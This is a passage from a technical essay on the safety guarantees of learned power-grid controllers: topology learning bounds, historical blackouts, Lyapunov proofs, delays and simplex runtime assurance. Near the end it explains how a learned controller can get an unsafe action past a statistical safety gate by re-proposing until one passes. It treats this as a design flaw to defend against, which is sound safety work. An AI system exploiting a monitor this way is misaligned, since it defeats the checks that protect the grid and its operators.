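On the small feeder, if the recorded matrix is right, the first step at bus 3 leaves a 0.02 change in squared voltage unexplained at both bus 1 and bus 2. A single measurement therefore rules out the recorded topology if changing loads can shift the squared voltage by at most 0.01 per step, but not if they can shift it by 0.03. The controller learns most from actions with large effects, but these also do the most harm when the matrix is wrong. In Yeh and colleagues' simulations, the model improved fastest while the voltage violations were at their worst.

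For a grid with several possible switch positions, Yeh and colleagues suggest starting from all weighted averages of the corresponding matrices. This makes the set convex and its nearest member easy to find, but the chosen matrix need not correspond to any real wiring. The controller needs a matrix that predicts well enough to act on, and it may never identify the actual switch positions.

### From no violations to finitely many

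The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Changes in load and generation never shift a squared voltage by more than $\eta$ in one step, and the operator knows an upper bound $\bar\eta$ on this figure.
2. The true matrix lies in a known, bounded, convex set $\mathcal X$.
3. For every matrix in $\mathcal X$ and every load condition that can occur, the inverters have some permitted setting that would bring all voltages at least $\bar\eta + \epsilon$ inside the limits. The extra room $\epsilon$ is for model error.

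If the operator knows $\eta$ itself, the number of steps at which any voltage breaks its limit is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma(m)}{\rho}\,\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal X) + 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\epsilon}{\|\bar q - \underline q\|_2}.$$

Here $\mathrm{diam}(\mathcal X)$ is the largest distance between two matrices in the set, and $\bar q$ and $\underline q$ are the inverters' upper and lower limits. The matrix for $n$ buses has $m = n(n+1)/2$ independent entries, and $\gamma(m)$ depends on the rule for picking the next matrix.

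The margin is large enough to prevent a violation whenever the chosen matrix is within a distance $\rho$ of the true one. If a violation happens, the true matrix and every other matrix that can explain the measurement must be more than $\rho$ from the chosen one, so the next choice must move by more than $\rho$. Under the picking rule, the choices can move a total distance of at most $\gamma(m)$ times the diameter of the set. Since each violation uses more than $\rho$ of that distance, only finitely many violations can occur.

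This guarantee is weaker than the certificates for a known model, which rule out violations altogether. The operator accepts violations for a time in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the switch records. The theorem doesn't limit how large the violations may be or set a date by which they must end. It also covers only the linear equations and a fixed topology. If a crew rewires the feeder, the controller has to start again, and violations may occur again.

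### The size of the bound

Yeh and colleagues' 56-bus Californian network has $n = 55$ buses besides the substation, so the matrix has 55 × 56 / 2 = 1,540 independent entries. For the picking rule they used, which always moves to the nearest consistent matrix, the known value is $\gamma(m) = \pi(m-1)m^{m/2}$, and so

$$\gamma(1540) = \pi \times 1539 \times 1540^{770} \approx 10^{2458}.$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and gave each inverter a range of 0.48 MVar, which makes $\rho$ about 0.028. The diameter follows from figures for the same network in an earlier version of the work, *Robust Online Voltage Control with an Unknown Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Those figures imply a size of about 165 for the true matrix and a diameter of about 330 for the widest set. The theorem then allows about $10^{2462}$ violations, although a controller taking one step every six seconds since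 the Big Bang would have taken fewer than $10^{17}$ steps. In the later case study the controller also had to learn the disturbance bound, which adds a dimension and raises the number of allowed violations to about $10^{2464}$.

A better picking rule, with $\gamma(m) = m/2$, would lower the bound to about 18 million violations, or nearly three and a half years of continuous violations, but Yeh and colleagues found it too slow to compute in so many dimensions. They call the bound for their own rule very conservative, and it plainly is. In the paper's 2022 version, the controller coped in simulation with a matrix about 66 away from the true one, while the proof guaranteed safety only up to a distance of 0.014. The theorem proves that the violations end, but only simulation gives reason to expect few of them.

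### The 56-bus case study

The simulations covered 24 hours in steps of six seconds, using measured loads and solar output. Yeh and colleagues produced a wrong starting matrix by multiplying each line's reactance by a random factor between 0 and 2 and shuffling the numbering of the buses. They repeated this four times for each level of prior knowledge. The table gives averages, with violations in squared kilovolts on a 12-kilovolt network.

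| Equations used to simulate the grid | What the controller knew | Steps with a violation | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | 662 | 0.43 | 4.40 |
| Linear | Connections among the first 14 buses | 917 | 0.34 | 4.93 |
| Linear | Those connections and their impedances | 1,086 | 0.57 | 2.55 |
| Linear | The whole matrix | 88 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear | Nothing | 16 | 0.68 | 2.74 |
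| Nonlinear | Connections among the first 14 buses | 0.5 | 2.21 | 2.90 |
| Nonlinear | Those connections and their impedances | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.45 |
| Nonlinear | The whole matrix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no prior knowledge and the linear equations, at least one voltage was outside its limits in about 4.6% of steps. Exceeding the upper limit by 4.40 squared kilovolts corresponds to a voltage of about 1.064 pu.

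None of these results tests the theorem, because the experiments did not meet Assumption 3. It would have required inverters with a range of more than ±0.528 MVar, but Yeh and colleagues used ±0.24 MVar because even a controller that knew the future would have needed ±0.238 MVar in the linear simulation. They also had to simplify the algorithm so that it compared candidate matrices with only 100 past observations at a time (the latest 20 and 80 random ones) and could cut into the safety margin when no action kept the full margin.

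The tight inverter limits probably explain some of the 88 violations that occurred when the controller knew the whole matrix. The controller also started with a disturbance estimate of zero, so it had no margin until it had seen some disturbances. Partial knowledge seems to have made the linear results worse, which is more surprising. This could be chance, since there were only four runs, with a standard deviation of 435 around the 662, although Yeh and colleagues observe that a more accurate matrix didn't always lead to fewer violations.

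The controller did much better on the nonlinear grid, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the algorithm's handling of model error doesn't explain all of the improvement. The linear equations exaggerate high voltages, so the same inverters probably had more capacity to spare on the nonlinear grid.

The 2022 version contains the clearest evidence that learning the matrix is worthwhile. It compares the full controller, which learns the matrix, with one that keeps its wrong starting matrix, in a linear simulation. When that matrix was 50% off, the fixed controller overcorrected its own mistakes and the voltages oscillated widely, which was worse than having no controller. The learning controller kept the voltages within the limits. Two simpler controllers that use no grid model also performed poorly, since their guarantees require constant loads and unlimited reactive power.

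In a last experiment, Yeh and colleagues replaced two lines at midday. Eventually no matrix in the set was consistent with all the measurements, which proved that the topology had changed, and the controller discarded its data and started again. As long as some matrix still fits, the test can't show whether the topology has changed, because the controller can attribute an unexplained voltage change to a larger disturbance.

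### Changes that the controller can see

Yeh and colleagues' controller calculates each action from an explicit matrix, which can be replaced when the grid's wiring changes. What a neural network has learned about the wiring is spread across its weights, so it can't be swapped out in the same way. If the operator's data show that a line has gone out of service, a gate or safety layer can switch to the new matrix and remain valid, but the network may still propose poor actions.

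de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, measured how poor. They trained neural networks to imitate a slow search program that relieves overloads on a 14-bus grid by switching connections in substations. The training data covered the full grid and six single-line outages. The test used outages of two other lines, and the networks received the correct line status throughout.

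The paper compares a plain network, which reads the grid's data as one long list, with graph networks, which combine the data of each piece of equipment with those of its neighbours. In a graph network, a lost connection changes the calculation itself. The table shows results for the unfamiliar outages, using the better of the two graph designs.

| Network | Same action as the search program | Days completed alone | Days completed with a simulator and search as backup |
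|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34.7% | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| Graph | 65.1% | 88.0% | 95.4% |
| Graph, trained on these outages | 80.7% | 92.7% | 98.5% |

On familiar outages, the plain network had matched the search program 76.6% of the time, so its accuracy more than halved. It completed more days than its accuracy might suggest because several actions are often good enough. A controller that did nothing completed 54.2% of the days.

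The backup simulates each proposed action and switches to a thorough search if the simulation shows a line exceeding its limit. It helped every network, but the graph network still failed on about one day in 22, compared with one in 68 after training on the right outages. The backup's simulator also had the correct topology. If its records had still shown the lost line in service, it would have approved actions based on the wrong topology.

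In *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks*, Jacob, Poddar and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to restore supply on a 123-bus feeder after storms or attacks. They trained it on 10,000 outage scenarios and tested it on 300 new ones, again with the failed switches marked in the controller's input. Adding a description of the feeder's larger-scale shape to a graph network reduced voltage violations by 6 to 8% and raised the energy supplied from 64–69% of demand to 68–73%. The remaining violations were large, averaging about 0.2 pu outside the band, probably because buses without supply count as violations.

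### Changes that never reach the controller

When the switch record is wrong, the neural network, the gate and the safety layer may all rely on the same error. Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*. They trained controllers to charge and discharge batteries on feeders with 34 and 69 buses, then moved one or two connections or a whole branch. The plain network received loads and battery-bus voltages but not the connections, so its inputs didn't directly show the change. The graph networks received the updated connections.

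All the controllers saved roughly as much money as before on most of the altered feeders, but one graph design's savings fell from 73% to about 55% of an ideal plan's in two cases. On the 69-bus feeder, the graph networks had smaller average voltage violations than the plain network after every change.

Knowing the new connections may not explain the graph networks' advantage, because they also had smaller average violations on the original 69-bus feeder, about 0.047 pu against 0.053, where the connections had not changed. A fairer test would run the same graph network twice on the altered feeder, once with the new connections and once with the old ones. When Gao and colleagues moved the graph networks to the other feeder without retraining, the networks saved much less, had more voltage violations, and in one case cost more than leaving the batteries idle.

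Many tests of switching controllers cannot reveal the effect of a wrong record of switch positions. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrects unsafe switching actions during training, and a simulator checks each correction before the controller learns from it. The trained controller is then tested in the same simulation environment. The test therefore shows improvements in overloads and survival time only for a grid whose switch positions always match the simulator's record.

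The safety layer in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) predicts voltages with a program trained only on measurements and actions. It uses no topology or line parameters, so it avoids the wrong switch records and phase labels that can cause errors in a gate. But its training data come from a grid with particular connections. After a crew moves a switch, the program will keep predicting the old response unless its inputs happen to reveal the change or someone retrains it.

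The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) lists unseen operating conditions and ongoing topology changes among the open challenges for graph-based voltage control. It also notes that graph methods currently lack the formal feasibility guarantees of classical solvers. For now, a utility that wants a guarantee during a topology change has to get it from a component outside the neural network. That component needs either the correct switch positions or, like Yeh and colleagues' controller, a set of possible positions that includes the correct ones.

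## Dynamics missing from the model

Even a gate with the right equations, ratings and switch positions calculates only the state in which the grid would settle after an action. The power-flow equations don't include time and describe a steady state, in which voltages and flows have stopped changing. A certificate based on them can't rule out that the grid will pass through a dangerous state before it settles, or that it will never settle.

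### One steady state, four outcomes

Suppose an action moves the voltage $v$ at some bus from 1.00 pu towards a new steady value $v^*$ of 1.04, and that the voltage behaves like a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot v + 2\zeta\omega_0 \dot v + \omega_0^2 (v - v^*) = 0$$

Here $\omega_0$ sets the speed of the swings and the damping ratio $\zeta$ sets how fast they die away. In a steady state both derivatives are zero, so $v = v^*$ whatever the damping. A power-flow program finds $v^*$ without using $\zeta$.

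| Damping ratio ζ | What the voltage does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Peaks at 1.047, then settles at 1.04 |
| 0.1 | Peaks at 1.069, then settles at 1.04 |
| 0 | Swings between 1.00 and 1.08 indefinitely |
| −0.05 | Swings grow by 37% each cycle |

With a limit of 1.05 pu, all four cases qualify for a steady-state certificate, but only the first stays within the limit. Wider ranges for the line impedances or loads would change $v^*$ but give the verifier no information about $\zeta$. In this equation, a margin as large as the step would cover the overshoot in the first three rows, but no margin would be enough for the last row because the swings keep growing.

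Protection relays can turn a brief excursion into a lasting change. If a relay disconnects a solar plant at 1.06 pu, the grid in the second row loses the plant on the first swing and moves toward a different steady state, which nobody has checked. Power-flow programs normally take the list of connected equipment as an input, but in a real grid that list depends partly on the path the grid takes to its steady state.

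A power-flow program can detect some voltage collapses, because its equations have no solution when customers demand more than the lines can deliver. But that limit changes from minute to minute, because a generator can exceed its normal reactive output only temporarily before an automatic limiter cuts it back. The voltage may therefore start to fall after the program has found a solution.

Engineers have separate dynamic models for these effects. NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010) describes how these models extend a power-flow model with power plant controls, the behaviour of some loads, power-electronic equipment and, for some studies, slower devices such as automatic transformer taps. Engineers use them to study behaviour that lasts from a few tens of milliseconds to many seconds. Dynamic models can also be incomplete, as western American utilities discovered in 1996. In that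 event and all the others described here, operators and conventional automatic equipment ran the grid, with no learned controller involved.

### The oscillation that the standard model damped

On 10 August 1996 the western North American grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the event in the dynamic model that the region's utilities shared for their studies.

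At 15:42, a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, some of which rose to 115% of their thermal ratings, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell. Five minutes later two more lines tripped, and then thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to disconnect because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. Just over a minute later, relays cut the main link between Oregon and California.

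In the simulation, the same sequence produced a stable, well-damped response. Voltages didn't decay, and the frequency dipped by only 60% of the recorded amount. Kosterev and colleagues had to change the model in five places before it behaved like the real grid.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | What the revised model represents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to Los Angeles | Two terminals, with simplified controls that held power constant | Four terminals, with controls that changed mode as voltages fell and made the power swing |
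| Automatic generation control | Absent | Extra output from three dams, which put more load on stressed lines |
| Large steam plants | Raised output as soon as frequency fell | No immediate response |
| Voltage controls on the lower Columbia | Missing or simplified | Controls and limiters that restricted reactive power within minutes |
| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | Drew constant current | A mixture that included motors, such as those in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

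Most of these are missing mechanisms. An engineer could have tried every plausible line impedance without putting automatic generation control into the model.

Kosterev and colleagues estimated from the recordings that the damping ratio was near zero at the start of the event, −2.66% after the dams raised their output and −7.62% just before the break-up. At −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before. The revised model gave 0%, −2.62% and −6.35% for the same stages.

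This close match is weaker evidence for the revised model than it looks, because the researchers changed the model after seeing the recordings. They changed the loads last, because the simulation still had too much damping. A model tuned to one disturbance may fail to reproduce another. NERC therefore recommends looking for the best match across several system conditions.

The evidence for a model failure is unusually direct because anyone can compare the simulation with the recording. But the model failure was only one of several causes. Trees, a failed relay and faulty protection at McNary triggered the outage, and the optimistic model hid how close the grid was to instability. One document published by the House Natural Resources Committee reports that McNary's generators tripped sooner than studies had led engineers to expect, and another reports that some utilities didn't know about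 line outages earlier that day. NERC cites the western outages of that summer as an example of what optimistic models can lead to.

Western utilities responded by testing their power plants. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the regional council required performance tests, with updates every five years, and used the results in its models.

### Protection settings that the operator didn't know about

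The blackout in South Australia on 28 September 2016 depended on a protection setting in wind turbines. Tornadoes damaged transmission lines, causing faults and six voltage dips in about two minutes. The turbines could ride through a single dip, but most of the affected ones were set to reduce output after more than a preset number of dips. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The link to the neighbouring state of Victoria overloaded and disconnected, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

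According to its own investigation, the Australian Energy Market Operator hadn't known about the counting feature, which was missing from the models it had received. The storm damage was severe, but the operator's simulations indicated that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating. Even an accurate study would have found nothing wrong if it examined only one fault at a time.

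Two disturbances near Odessa, Texas, show the same problem with solar plants. In May 2021, after a fault lasting a fraction of a second at a gas-fired power station, solar plants over a wide area cut their output by about 1,100 MW. A similar fault in June 2022 cut solar output by about 1,700 MW. NERC's investigators traced the losses to protection and control functions in the inverters and plant controllers, and found that the models supplied by plant owners often couldn't reproduce them. Neither event caused a blackout, but a gate that assumed the plants would stay connected would have been wrong by more than 1,000 MW.

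In Brazil in 2023, a single 500-kilovolt line tripped and set off a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. The operator didn't know the grid was running with this risk because its real-time tools used inaccurate models of inverter-based plants.

Modeling every control and relay isn't practical. Yamashita, Renner and colleagues note in *Industrial Recommendation of Modeling of Inverter Based Generators for Power System Dynamic* that the right selection of protections, controls and capabilities depends on the phenomenon under study. Before building the model, an engineer therefore has to decide which kinds of trouble to look for.

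### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Investigators called it the first blackout of its kind, driven by overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators. Experts from two unaffected operators led the panel (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026), which published its final report in March 2026.

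Two oscillations preceded the collapse. The first, at 0.63 Hz, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and the panel traced it to unstable power converters in an area of southern Spain. Bialek (2026) attributes it more specifically to malfunctioning controls at an unnamed solar plant. The second, at 0.2 Hz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and was a known pattern in which large regions of the European grid swing against each other.

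Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describe the resulting voltages as still within the operational range. A gate that checked only the steady state would presumably have approved each action.

By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages on the 400-kilovolt grid were below 420 kilovolts. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the final report, large renewable plants then reduced their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants run at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their active power, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the most absorbing setting in use, cutting output by 500 MW removes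 about 100 megavars of absorption. This raises the voltage when the grid needs more absorption.

At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in the following two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage higher, which disconnected more plants. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The emergency plans in Spain and Portugal activated as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for generation shortages that lower the frequency, and they couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

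EPRI offers a plausible mechanism for the first disconnection that depends as much on a control's timing as on its setting. Many Spanish renewable plants connect to the 400-kilovolt grid through a transformer with an automatic tap changer, which adjusts the voltage on the plants' side. Tap changers typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first move to avoid reacting to every brief fluctuation. Some voltages that day rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. If the grid side rises from 415 to 430 kilovolts before the tap moves, the 220-kilovolt side rises by the same 3.6%, or about 8 kilovolts. A relay there can then disconnect the plants while the main grid is still within its limits. A power-flow calculation that assumes the tap changer has finished adjusting would show a normal voltage on both sides.

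According to an extract from the final report, reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the Spanish voltage was above 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, but the European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. None of the oscillations met the scale's criteria either. The scale is for classifying incidents afterwards, but a controller's safety specification could easily contain a similar threshold. A verifier would then correctly certify that a grid seconds from collapse met the specification.

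### Model failure or shortage of equipment

The published evidence for a model failure in Spain is weaker than the evidence from 1996. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), however, Spain's transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, states that its daily calculations always assumed that all generators met their obligations. It blames certain plants for not absorbing the required reactive power.

Red Eléctrica is a party to the dispute, but the panel confirmed part of this account. Several large conventional generators reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time. The panel also found that the rules didn't specify how quickly generators had to respond, so a plant could meet its obligations and still be of little use in a fast voltage rise. Relays disconnected some plants at voltages below the required thresholds, in some cases without any delay. Small rooftop solar systems,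 which grid operators mostly couldn't see, also disconnected.

These findings show that the real generators differed from the assumed ones, but not how far the operator's simulations were from the recordings, because nobody has published a comparison of the kind Kosterev and colleagues did. EPRI complains that the investigation reports available to it don't list the lines and generators included in the day-ahead study. EPRI wrote its review before the final report, and Iberdrola and Endesa, two companies with power plants in Spain, paid for the review.

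Spain was also short of suitable equipment, which no model could have changed. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia wouldn't have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe. At 12:32, only 58% of the capacity of the shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had to switch them by hand, and they had disconnected some when the oscillations lowered the voltage. The night before, one of two generators assigned to control voltage in the southwest had been declared unavailable, and the operator hadn't scheduled a replacement.

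The grid's formal limits also left little margin for error. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A certificate that every voltage stays below 435 kilovolts would have provided almost no protection against a cascade, because a small overshoot could start one.

ENTSO-E maintains a dynamic model of the continental grid, but it focused the second version on frequency and on oscillations between regions, neither of which was the final mechanism here. The panel doesn't name that model as a cause in its published summary. It does recommend sharing dynamic models between operators and creating a common snapshot of the grid immediately after a major event, so that engineers can simulate what happened.

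A fast collapse doesn't always mean that dynamics were missing from the model. On 13 November 2025 the utility PacifiCorp switched off a 500-kilovolt line in Wyoming for planned work, after its contingency analysis had found no violations. The voltage nearby collapsed to 0.28 pu, and relays tripped a second line within 0.4 seconds. About 250,000 customers lost power. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) found that the analysis had used wrong operating limits and reactive capability figures for the generators, and that its low-voltage alarms were switched off. With correct numbers, the analysis might well have given a warning without simulating how the collapse would unfold.

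One part of the Wyoming event does concern behaviour missing from the models. An automatic scheme was supposed to disconnect wind generation if a major line opened. PacifiCorp had raised the scheme's trigger level before the work, so the scheme did not activate. The organisations overseeing the region had made different assumptions about the scheme in their models.

### A stability proof for a learned frequency controller

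A Lyapunov guarantee goes further than a power-flow certificate because it concerns the path. Suppose a region sends surplus power $P$ to a much larger grid along one line, and a neural network controls a battery in the region. Let $\delta$ be the angle by which the region's voltage runs ahead of the larger grid's, and $\omega$ the deviation of its frequency from normal. A standard model of the motion is

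$$\dot\delta = \omega, \qquad M\dot\omega = P - K\sin\delta - D\omega - u(\omega)$$

where $M$ is the region's inertia, $K$ the strength of the line, $D$ the natural damping and $u(\omega)$ the power that the battery absorbs on the network's instruction. At rest, $\omega$ is zero, the battery is idle and the line carries the whole surplus, so $P = K\sin\delta^*$ for some angle $\delta^*$ below 90 degrees.

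The proof uses an energy-like function:

$$E = \tfrac12 M\omega^2 + K\big[\cos\delta^* - \cos\delta - (\delta-\delta^*)\sin\delta^*\big]$$

It is zero at rest and positive everywhere nearby. Differentiating it along the motion gives

$$\dot E = \omega\,(P - K\sin\delta - D\omega - u(\omega)) + K(\sin\delta - \sin\delta^*)\,\omega$$

and, since $P = K\sin\delta^*$, nearly everything cancels:

$$\dot E = -D\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega).$$

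If the battery absorbs power when the frequency is high and supplies power when it is low, $u(\omega)$ has the same sign as $\omega$. Then $E$ can never rise, and the region returns to rest after any small enough disturbance. A designer can build the sign condition into the network, for example by allowing only increasing functions that pass through zero, and training can then produce any such function. The frequency controller cited by Su and colleagues, whose structure guarantees stability whatever it learns, relies on a similar argument.

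The Lyapunov proof depends on the form of the equations and doesn't require exact parameter values. It holds for every positive $M$, $D$ and $K$, as long as the line is strong enough to carry the surplus, so an engineer could misjudge the inertia by a factor of two without invalidating it. On the solar feeder, by contrast, one wrong resistance was enough to invalidate the guarantee.

| What the proof assumes | What a real grid adds |
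|---|---|
| The network responds to the frequency at this instant | Time for measurement, communication and calculation |
| It adjusts the battery continuously | Updates at intervals |
| The battery delivers exactly $u(\omega)$ | An inverter with its own control loops and a current limit |
| Voltages are fixed, so $K$ is constant | Voltages that sag or rise during the disturbance |
| $P$ is constant | Loads and power plants that respond to voltage and frequency |
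| All equipment stays connected | Protection relays |

Several of these assumptions failed on the western grid in 1996, when voltages sagged, power plants responded and thirteen generators disconnected. In Spain, voltages and relays were the main causes of the failure. A frequency controller with a correct safety proof would not have protected the Spanish grid, because the proof assumes that voltages are fixed.

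### What delay does to the proof

The effect of a delay is easy to calculate for small oscillations. Suppose the network has learned the simple rule $u = k\omega$, but the battery responds $\tau$ seconds late. For a steady oscillation with $f$ cycles per second, the average rate at which the region loses energy is proportional to

$$D + k\cos(2\pi f\tau).$$

With no delay this is $D + k$, so the controller adds to the natural damping. If the delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle, the cosine turns negative and the battery adds energy to the oscillation.

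The table uses $D = 1$ and $k = 4$ (in arbitrary units), a delay of half a second, and the two frequencies that appeared in Spain. The calculation is only an illustration, not a model of the Spanish grid.

| Oscillation | Battery idle | Controller, no delay | Controller, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 Hz | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.63 Hz | 1 | 5 | −0.6 |

The delayed controller still damps the slow oscillation very well, but it amplifies the faster one, which would have died out if the battery had done nothing. An engineer who tested the controller only on the slow oscillation would see good damping and miss this problem.

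Training can make this worse. In a simulator without delay, a larger $k$ settles the frequency sooner, so rewarding quick recovery favours a larger $k$ unless the penalty for battery use is too large. The proof sets no upper limit on $k$. But with the half-second delay, $k = 2$ would leave a small positive damping of 0.2 at 0.63 Hz, while $k = 4$, which scores better in training, would make the oscillation grow.

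Updating at intervals causes a similar failure. Suppose a voltage controller removes a deviation $x$ at the rate $\dot x = -kx$. In continuous time $x^2$ always falls, so the controller is stable for every positive $k$. If it measures the voltage only every $h$ seconds and holds its rate of correction in between, the deviation after one interval is

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1 - kh)\,x.$$

With $k = 0.5$ per second and an update every second, the deviation halves each time. With an update every five seconds, it is multiplied by −1.5, so the voltage overshoots further at every step. The controller is stable only if $kh$ is less than 2. This is one reason to cap how steeply a voltage controller may respond, as in the one that Su and colleagues cite. The cap has to reflect how strongly the real voltage reacts to the controls, so it depends on accurate grid data in a way that the frequency proof doesn't.

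Once the delay is in the model, an ordinary margin works again. In the frequency example, if $k$ is smaller than $D$, then $D + k\cos(2\pi f\tau)$ is positive for every delay and every frequency, so the designer has to consider that there may be a delay but doesn't need to know how long it is. This limit on $k$ makes the controller weaker. It can at best double the natural damping, whereas $k = 4$ would have multiplied it by five.

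Evidence that missing dynamics have broken a certified learned controller on a grid is indirect, and comes from calculations like these and from failures in conventional equipment. In January 2019, for example, a bad voltage measurement at one steam turbine in Florida caused an oscillation near 0.25 Hz that interacted with the natural swings of the wider grid. The oscillation lasted about 18 minutes, according to NERC, until the plant's operator shut the turbine down. No learned controller was involved, but a battery acting two seconds late would have amplified an oscillation of that frequency.

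Inverters, through which many learned controllers would act, make the gap between the model and the real system harder to close. Bialek notes that they are fully programmable and contain many additional control loops, which may accidentally interact in harmful ways. He lists many cases of spontaneous oscillation around the world and says the phenomenon is not well understood. Engineers can't account for these interactions in a Lyapunov proof, as they could for a known delay, until someone has identified them.

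## Checking the model while the controller runs

Nobody can list every wrong record and unknown control setting before a learned controller starts work, but an operator can look for their effects while it runs. Runtime monitoring compares the model's predictions with the meter readings that follow. If they differ too much, a simpler controller takes over. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI propose much the same safeguard in reply to critics who doubt their world models.

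For the solar feeder with the wrong resistance, the model predicts a far-end voltage of 1.020 pu at an export of 0.5, but a meter there would show about 1.032 pu. A monitor that compares the two would detect the mismatch, because the gap of 0.012 pu is about four times the error of a meter accurate to 0.3%. Both voltages are within the limit, so the operator would find the bad record while it is still harmless.

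The monitor needs a tolerance, since no prediction is exact. A natural choice is $k$, the margin from the earlier proof, which assumed that the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most that much. A monitor can test the assumption after every step:

$$|x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1}| \le k$$

If the test fails, the assumption behind the margin is false. The assumption can still fail at the next step after a test passes, because the test covers only the step just taken. An alarm alone also doesn't make the grid safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that runtime assurance also needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

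### A proven backup for an unproven controller

The standard design for switching is the simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) credits it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove a fast one correct. They let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however the fast program works.

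A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody knows what the right command would be. Sha therefore checks only whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A decision module lets the learned controller act as long as the next state will be recoverable, and otherwise switches to the backup.

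Suppose a voltage must stay below 1.05 pu and can rise by at most 0.004 pu a second, and the backup controller needs two seconds to stop a rise. The backup can then rescue the grid from any voltage up to 1.05 − 2 × 0.004 = 1.042 pu. If the decision module checks once a second, the voltage can rise by another 0.004 pu before the next check, so the module has to switch to the backup at 1.038 pu. This shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the system can move in one time step, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as a common technique.

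The backup can be very crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, where the backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the design to a learned grid controller. A microgrid is a small network with its own generators that can run connected to the main grid or alone. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage of a solar inverter. The backup is a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to the deviation in reactive power. The researchers first compute a barrier function $h$ that is positive only in recoverable states. At each step, the decision module extrapolates $h$ one control period ahead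 from its present value and rates of change, which gives $\hat h(x,u)$ for state $x$ and proposed action $u$. The backup takes over if

$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$$

where $\lambda(u)$ is the largest possible error of the extrapolation. It also takes over near the edge of the region for which that error bound holds.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup then stays in control permanently in the traditional simplex design. Damare and colleagues hand control back once $h$ is large enough to stay positive for several more periods at its present rate of change. They report that the microgrid stayed safe in an industry-standard real-time simulator, even when they attacked the neural network. This is better evidence than a matched-model test because the simulator presumably represents the equipment in more detail than the equations behind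 $h$ do.

The attraction of simplex is that engineers can retrain or replace the neural network without repeating the safety proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can fail when the gate judges each proposal by a statistical test. Suppose the test wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the controller keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

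$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, because many planners simply try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the gate to work out a whole set of permitted actions beforehand and limit the risk that any of them is unsafe. The number of attempts then makes no difference.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

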